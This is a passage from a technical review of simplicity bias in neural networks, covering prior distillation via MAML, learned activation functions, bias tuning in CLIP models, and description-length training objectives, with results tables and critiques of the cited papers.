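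Research from 2026 extends the method, but researchers disagree about why it works. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), found benefits for natural language, code and informal mathematics in models with up to 1.3 billion weights, trained on up to 10 billion tokens. They transferred different parts of the pretrained network separately and found that the feed-forward layers mattered for natural language and the attention layers for code. Hu and colleagues instead emphasized attention heads, though they tested grammar in particular. As its title indicates, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) rejects the grammatical explanation.

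### Distilling a preference for short descriptions

A more ambitious method tries to give a network a complete prior, including an explicit preference for simplicity. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), McCoy and Griffiths start with a Bayesian model that builds formal languages out of basic operations and gives higher probability to definitions with fewer operations. They draw many languages from this prior and use them to tune the starting weights of an LSTM.

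The tuning method is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML). In each round, a copy of the network trains briefly on strings from one language, and its loss on new strings determines how to change the original starting weights:

θ ← θ − β ∇L_new(θ′)

where θ′ stands for the copy's weights after its brief training, β is a step size, and the gradient is with respect to the original weights θ. The original therefore never has to master a language. It only has to become a good place to start learning one. The procedure runs for 25,000 rounds, and the final choice is the version with the lowest loss on 500 other languages.

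Critics question whether good starting weights amount to a prior. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) finds that the procedure doesn't transfer a simplicity bias, and that tuning on a single formal language is sometimes enough. A single language can't show how probability should fall as definitions get longer, so any benefit from it must come from something else. The paper attributes the benefit to useful mechanisms that the network acquires, such as counters. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) accepts that MAML may produce good starting weights but rejects the claim that it distills the prior.

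Learning quickly is weak evidence of a preference for simplicity, because a network that can already count will learn both simple and complicated counting languages faster. A better test would give the tuned network strings that fit two languages, one with a shorter definition than the other, and measure how often it follows each one when it generalizes. If the prior has transferred, changing the probabilities in the Bayesian model should change those frequencies by a predictable amount.

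The case for transferring a prior is stronger when a network learns from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Feder and Urbanke's transformers matched the priors implied by their training data almost exactly. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) uses this kind of learning by training a network on data sampled from a Bayesian model and then fine-tuning it on human behavior. Fine-tuning can also change the bias, so the bias would have to be tested again afterward.

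### When less bias helps

Gangavarapu and colleagues argue that weakening simplicity bias improves generalization, but Dragutinović and colleagues argue that losing it makes generalization worse. Both groups start from the same linear attention model and use the term in much the same way, to mean that gradient descent learns strong features well before weak ones. However, the features that are useful on the test differ between the two papers.

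| Experiment | What gradient descent favors | What more even learning adds | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems, hard ones duplicated | Patterns in easy problems | Methods for harder problems | Higher |
| Digits with a bright spurious pixel | The pixel | The digit's shape | Higher |
| Digits with a faint spurious pixel | The digit's shape | The pixel | Lower |
| Several inputs and outputs with one shared rule | The shared rule | A separate rule for each pairing | Lower |

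The first row assumes that duplication works as Gangavarapu and colleagues propose. Nguyen and colleagues state the conditions they assume for such a benefit: clean training data, test data from the same distribution, and features that are all relevant to the task. Under those conditions, a feature learned late is useful almost by definition, as long as the model learns it well enough. The pixel experiments break these conditions because the pixel is missing or misleading in the test images.

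The shared-rule experiment is different because it has no misleading feature. Gradient descent's preference for few effective units helps there because the solution that works for new pairings is also the simplest, as measured by the rank of the hidden layer.

The disagreement is therefore more about the data than about the bias. It also makes duplicating late-learned examples without checking them less safe. A model may learn an example late because the example requires a difficult but general method, is rare, or has a wrong answer. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned the correct rule first and memorized the wrong labels much later, if at all. A proxy model trained on such data would put many of the mislabeled examples in the hard cluster, and the method would then duplicate them.

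## Changing the bias through architecture and training objective

Besides changing the optimizer or the data, developers can change the simplicity bias by modifying the network itself or adding a measure of complexity to the loss. The activation function is a natural place to start, because *Neural Redshift* found that replacing it strongly affects how complex a random network is. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned a separate activation function for each task, then checked whether the resulting networks were more or less complex than ReLU networks.

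### Learning an activation function

Teney and colleagues define an activation function by its height at about 50 points between −5 and 5, with straight lines joining the points. Changing the heights can produce a ReLU, a wave or a jagged curve. To find good heights, they run one training process inside another. The inner process trains a small network from random weights on part of the data, keeping the activation function fixed. The outer process adjusts the heights to lower that network's loss on other examples. Each round uses new starting weights and a new split of the data. The finished function replaces ReLU in ordinary training.

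On four standard image classification data sets, networks with learned activation functions were about as accurate as ReLU networks. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a curve very similar to GELU, which researchers had found by trial and error. Starting from a flat line instead led to wave-like functions that worked equally well. ReLU's bias is therefore close to the best for these images, though it isn't the only good one.

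The results changed when the network had to give the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten outputs. The supplement to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* gives the percentage accuracy of networks with four hidden layers. The last column averages its results for functions learned on the other three data sets.

| Images | ReLU | Function learned on the same images | Functions learned on other images |
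|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.7 | 79.7 | 61.0 |
| Clothing | 73.9 | 75.1 | 73.6 |
| House numbers | 42.9 | 54.1 | 40.6 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.1 | 22.6 | 20.4 |

Teney and colleagues found that more complex networks were more accurate at predicting numbers, but not at choosing classes. They measured complexity by total variation, the sum of every rise and fall in a network's output along a straight line from one training example to another. Complexity probably helps with predicting numbers because similar images can need very different outputs. A handwritten 3 looks much like an 8, but a network with one output has to jump from 3 to 8 between them.

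The supplement describes the transfer between data sets as positive, but the last column doesn't support that, since its values are below ReLU's for three of the four data sets.

Neural networks also tend to do worse than decision trees on tabular data, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such data sets, learned activation functions closed the gap, and learning a separate function for each column worked best. The best level of complexity varied between data sets, and ReLU did fairly well on those where low complexity was best.

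Teney and colleagues also tried images that combine a handwritten digit with a photograph, much like those of Shah and colleagues. ReLU networks used only the digit. They then tuned an activation function on examples where only the photograph indicated the right answer, and networks with this function relied more on the photograph. This method requires knowing which feature is spurious, and with enough training the networks still came to rely mainly on the digit.

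The gains were largest in arithmetic. With a learned activation function, networks mastered addition modulo 27 about ten times faster, not counting the time spent searching for the function, and grokking almost disappeared. Here the functions did transfer between tasks. Teney and colleagues scored each function on 22 tasks by its speed or accuracy relative to the best result on that task. A single function tuned on all the tasks averaged 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

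The function learned for modular addition looks like a sine wave, which suits sums that return to zero at 27. A wave is complex by total variation because it rises and falls many times, but its formula is short. By description length, a network with this activation function may have just as strong a preference for simplicity as a ReLU network, but the functions it can express compactly are different.

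The search takes a lot of compute because every outer step trains a network from scratch. Teney and colleagues used narrow networks and short runs, did everything on one laptop, and did not try the method on large models. The learned functions also worked in wider networks, so a search on a small network might be enough to find functions for a large one.

### Larger image models

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias of CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI had already trained to match images with captions. In the convolutional versions, called ResNets, they replaced ReLU with a curve whose smoothness depends on a number β. At β = 1 the curve is ReLU, and lower values make it smoother and strengthen the bias. In a transformer version, called a ViT, they multiplied the scale of each layer normalization by a factor γ.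 Values above 1 weaken the bias, and values below 1 strengthen it.

They also needed a better measure of simplicity bias, because doubling a model's outputs doubles the total variation without changing the shape of the function. They separated images into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies), gradually blended either the coarse patterns or the fine detail of a second image into the first, and recorded how much the output changed. Their measure is the sensitivity to coarse patterns divided by the sensitivity to fine detail. In the fine-tuned ResNet-50, this ratio rose from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.42 at β = 0.6, while a measure based on total variation hardly changed.

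The best strength depended on the task:

| Test after fine-tuning | ResNet-50, unchanged | ResNet-50, best β | ViT, unchanged | ViT, best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two variants, accuracy | 90.74 | 92.05 (β = 0.7) | 93.69 | 93.99 (γ = 0.9) |
| Wildlife photographs, F1 score | 34.94 | 36.61 (β = 0.9) | 35.27 | 36.73 (γ = 1.1) |
| Accuracy under a gradient-based attack | 41.21 | 41.21 (β = 1) | 21.72 | 32.54 (γ = 1.5) |

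Chang and colleagues suggest that a stronger bias works better on CIFAR-10 because its tiny images contain mostly coarse patterns, while wildlife photographs require attention to detail. Their evidence for the wildlife photographs is weak. On photographs from outside the training distribution, the ViT scored 26.63 at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 1.2, up from 24.70 at γ = 1. Strengthening and weakening the bias therefore helped equally, which looks more like noise than a sign that the task benefits from a particular bias strength.

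The attack in the last row uses the model's gradients to find small changes to an image that cause errors. A smoother network may give the attacker more useful gradients. In line with this, a weaker bias had no clear advantage under an attack that used only the model's output scores. Under that attack, the ViT was most robust at γ = 1, and the two ResNets at β = 0.9 and 0.8.

### From images to text

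None of these models generates text, and Chang and colleagues' measure relies on spatial frequencies, which have no obvious equivalent in language. Teney and colleagues suggest one link to language models. A transformer's embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, can learn whatever vectors are useful, so it acts much like a separate activation function for each column of a table. A transformer could therefore apply a simple function to the vectors and still treat the tokens in a complicated way.

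Two papers bring the search for activation functions closer to language models. *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) uses an evolutionary search on small networks and synthetic data. It finds functions that work better outside the training distribution without losing accuracy inside it, where standard functions are hard to beat. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) learns an activation function to improve generalization in transformers, then keeps it fixed. It also examines whether the biases that suit different tasks are compatible.

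*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) concludes that language models can gain from a bias suited to a particular domain. Such a gain alone would not show that simplicity bias had changed in strength, because an activation function also affects other preferences. In Teney and colleagues' experiments with house numbers, networks with different activation functions differed in accuracy at the same level of complexity.

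### Weight decay and description length

Most large models train with weight decay, a penalty in the loss on the size of the weights. In its basic form, it adds λ Σ w² to the loss, where w runs over all the weights and λ sets the strength. This is an imperfect way to control complexity, because a rule can be short to state and still need large weights.

Consider a network that copies one bit x through a single hidden unit:

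hidden = max(0, wx − w/2)
probability that the answer is 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = w · hidden − w/2

| w | Probability of the right answer for 0 | Probability of the right answer for 1 | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 73% | 10 |
| 20 | 99.995% | Almost 100% | 1,000 |

The rule is the same in both rows and takes about as long to describe in each, but the confident version has a weight penalty 100 times larger. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-bit version of this network, also with w = 20.

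Small weights can also contain a lot of information. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights 0.1 and 0.02234, which are 1/10 and 1117/50,000 as fractions. Writing the numerator and denominator in binary takes 5 bits for the first and 27 for the second, yet the penalty on squared weights is about 20 times larger for 0.1.

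Weight decay corresponds to a description length only under a code based on a single bell curve centered on zero, like the one for weight changes in fine-tuning. Under that code, a network whose weights repeat a few values has as long a description as one with a thousand different values of similar size.

Abudy and colleagues compared the penalties by starting from small recurrent networks that already predicted a formal language perfectly, then optimizing them further. A suitable objective should leave such a network alone or replace it with one just as good. Description length changes in jumps as a fraction changes, so it has no useful gradient. The researchers used a genetic algorithm instead, which makes random changes and keeps the networks that score best. The table shows how far the loss on test strings ended above the lowest possible value:

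| Penalty | Nested brackets of two kinds | Small fragment of English |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Sum of absolute weights | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| Sum of squared weights | 21.3% | 21.0% |
| None, but with a limit on network size | 12.5% | 39.4% |

On the bracket task, both weight penalties did worse than no penalty. Even the description-length objective did not keep the perfect network. It led to one that took 252 fewer bits to describe but about 9 more to encode the training strings, a lower total and therefore better under that objective. More training data would make the perfect network more competitive.

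Abudy and colleagues repeated the test on three simpler languages with gradient descent, which couldn't use description length. Both weight penalties moved the networks further from the right predictions than training without one did. The team tried only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might move them less.

### An objective based on program length

The length of a description depends on the choice of code, but for Kolmogorov complexity that choice changes the length by at most a constant. Shaw and colleagues asked whether a transformer's training objective could have a similar guarantee.

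Let α(h) be the prior probability of a set of weights h, so that stating the weights takes −log₂ α(h) bits. The objective is the total cost of the weights and of the labels Y given the inputs X:

−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X, h)

Shaw and colleagues call such an objective asymptotically optimal if, for transformers of every size and for every data set, its lowest value is at most

min over f of [K_R(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f)] + c

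Here K_R(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f within a limit R on time and memory. The constant c must not depend on the data or on R. Larger transformers correspond to larger values of R. As R grows without bound, the network that minimizes the objective compresses any data set as well as any other code of this two-part form, up to a constant.

To prove that such objectives exist for transformers, Shaw and colleagues used their ALTA compiler to build a transformer that can run any program within its limits. The program is stored in extra tokens before the input, one bit per token, and the attention and feed-forward weights act as an interpreter that runs it. More layers allow more computing steps, and more tokens allow more memory.

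The interpreter is the same for every program, so its description length is part of the constant. The researchers can then choose a prior under which each bit of the program adds one bit to the total description length. A 100-bit program adds 100 bits whether the transformer is large or small.

This guarantee applies to very large networks and data sets. On a small data set, the constant could outweigh any saving. The proof covers only encoders that classify their input, and Shaw and colleagues leave GPT-style models to future work.

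The version they built for training uses a mixture of several bell curves as its prior, rather than a single one, and doesn't require the network to imitate a computer. Training adjusts the curves' positions, widths and shares. The weights in a group share one mixture, so they take few bits to describe if they cluster at a few values. Suppose 90% of 1,000 weights are 0 and the rest are 20. A mixture with a narrow peak at each value can encode them in about 470 bits. If every 20 became a 40, the weights would take no more bits to encode, but the weight-decay penalty would quadruple.

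To make the objective differentiable, each weight has a range of possible values rather than a single one. Training draws weights at random from these ranges and minimizes

D_KL(ranges, mixture) − log₂ p(Y | X)

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the weights, which is smaller when a weight can vary without hurting the model's predictions. Describing the mixture adds a small, fixed number of bits. Shaw and colleagues prove that this objective is also asymptotically optimal if the layers share their weights.

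### Does training find the simple solution?

Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity by training 42-layer transformers on strings of up to 20 bits and evaluating them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. Some runs started from random weights, and another started from compiled weights for the sequential program, which updates a running answer one position at a time.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
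|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Under the objective, the compiled solution is more than 3,000 times shorter than the one that training with Adam found from random weights. The compiled solution has a far lower loss and generalizes perfectly, but Adam did not reach it. With SGD, the transformer did not even fit the training strings.

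Parity is an especially hard test, since Hahn and Rofin showed that its solutions are isolated and fragile. But the same failure appeared when a small network only had to copy four bits. With hand-chosen starting weights, the total description length was 99 bits. With random starting weights, the best of five settings ended at 337 bits, although the network copied every bit correctly. When the researchers penalized the description length of the weights most heavily, training reduced it to 3 bits, but the network was right only 54% of the time.

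In the copying network, the peaks of the mixture had merged into one broad peak, making the prior much like the single bell curve behind weight decay. Shaw and colleagues suspect this merging is part of the problem. It may be hard to avoid when training starts from random weights. Those weights are spread out, so a broad peak describes them in the fewest bits, and under a broad peak, moving a weight to a value that others share saves few bits.

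An objective can therefore favor the right solution without enabling gradient descent to reach it. The loss ranks possible networks, but gradient descent only follows the slope from its starting point. Abudy and colleagues attribute networks' approximate solutions to the objective and propose a differentiable substitute for description length as one remedy. Shaw and colleagues used such a substitute, but gradient descent still did not reach the preferred solution.

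Abudy and colleagues don't show that a genetic search would solve the problem either, because every run in their experiments began with a perfect network in the population. They cite earlier work in which a search with the same kind of objective found perfect networks for several formal languages but failed on nested brackets of two kinds because the search was too limited.

Dynamical simplicity bias arises because gradient descent reaches solutions with few effective units early, even though the loss has no simplicity term. This bias can only lead to solutions that are simple in that sense, and the sequential program for parity apparently isn't one of them.

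### Cost, timing and scale

| | Architecture | Description-length objective |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Usually before pretraining, with some later adjustments possible | Throughout training |
| Main cost | A search that trains many small networks | Extra computation and memory at every training step |
| Largest models in the experiments by Teney, Chang, Abudy and Shaw and their colleagues | CLIP image models | A 42-layer transformer with vectors of 128 numbers, trained on bit strings |

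Changing the architecture takes little work once someone has found a good design, and sometimes it doesn't even require more training. When Chang and colleagues smoothed the activation function of a pretrained ResNet-50, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 70.4% to 73.5%. ResNet-101 did not improve on CIFAR-10. These figures use the best value of the smoothing parameter β for each data set, and ordinary ReLU was one of the options, so the result could not be worse than ReLU.

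Shaw and colleagues' objective needs at least two numbers for each weight, one for its typical value and one for its range. Each training step ran every example through two random versions of the network and used 100 more random draws to estimate the penalty on the weights. The extra memory and computation may be practical for a large model, but there is little reason to use them until training can find the solutions that score best under the objective.

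Simpler loss terms already work in language models, but they don't reward short descriptions. For example, the noise-stability regularizer rewards stable outputs, and the KL penalty used in fine-tuning rewards closeness to an earlier model.

The theory also suggests a possible method that takes less compute, which is to leave a model's weights unchanged and search for the shortest prompt that makes it fit a set of examples. If the prompt uses a fixed vocabulary and the search also chooses its length, Shaw and colleagues' bound is worse than the ideal only by the bits needed to state that length, such as 10 bits for prompts of up to 1,024 tokens. They note that this would be consistent with encouraging experimental results on prompt optimization, but they have not extended the proof to pretrained GPT-style models.
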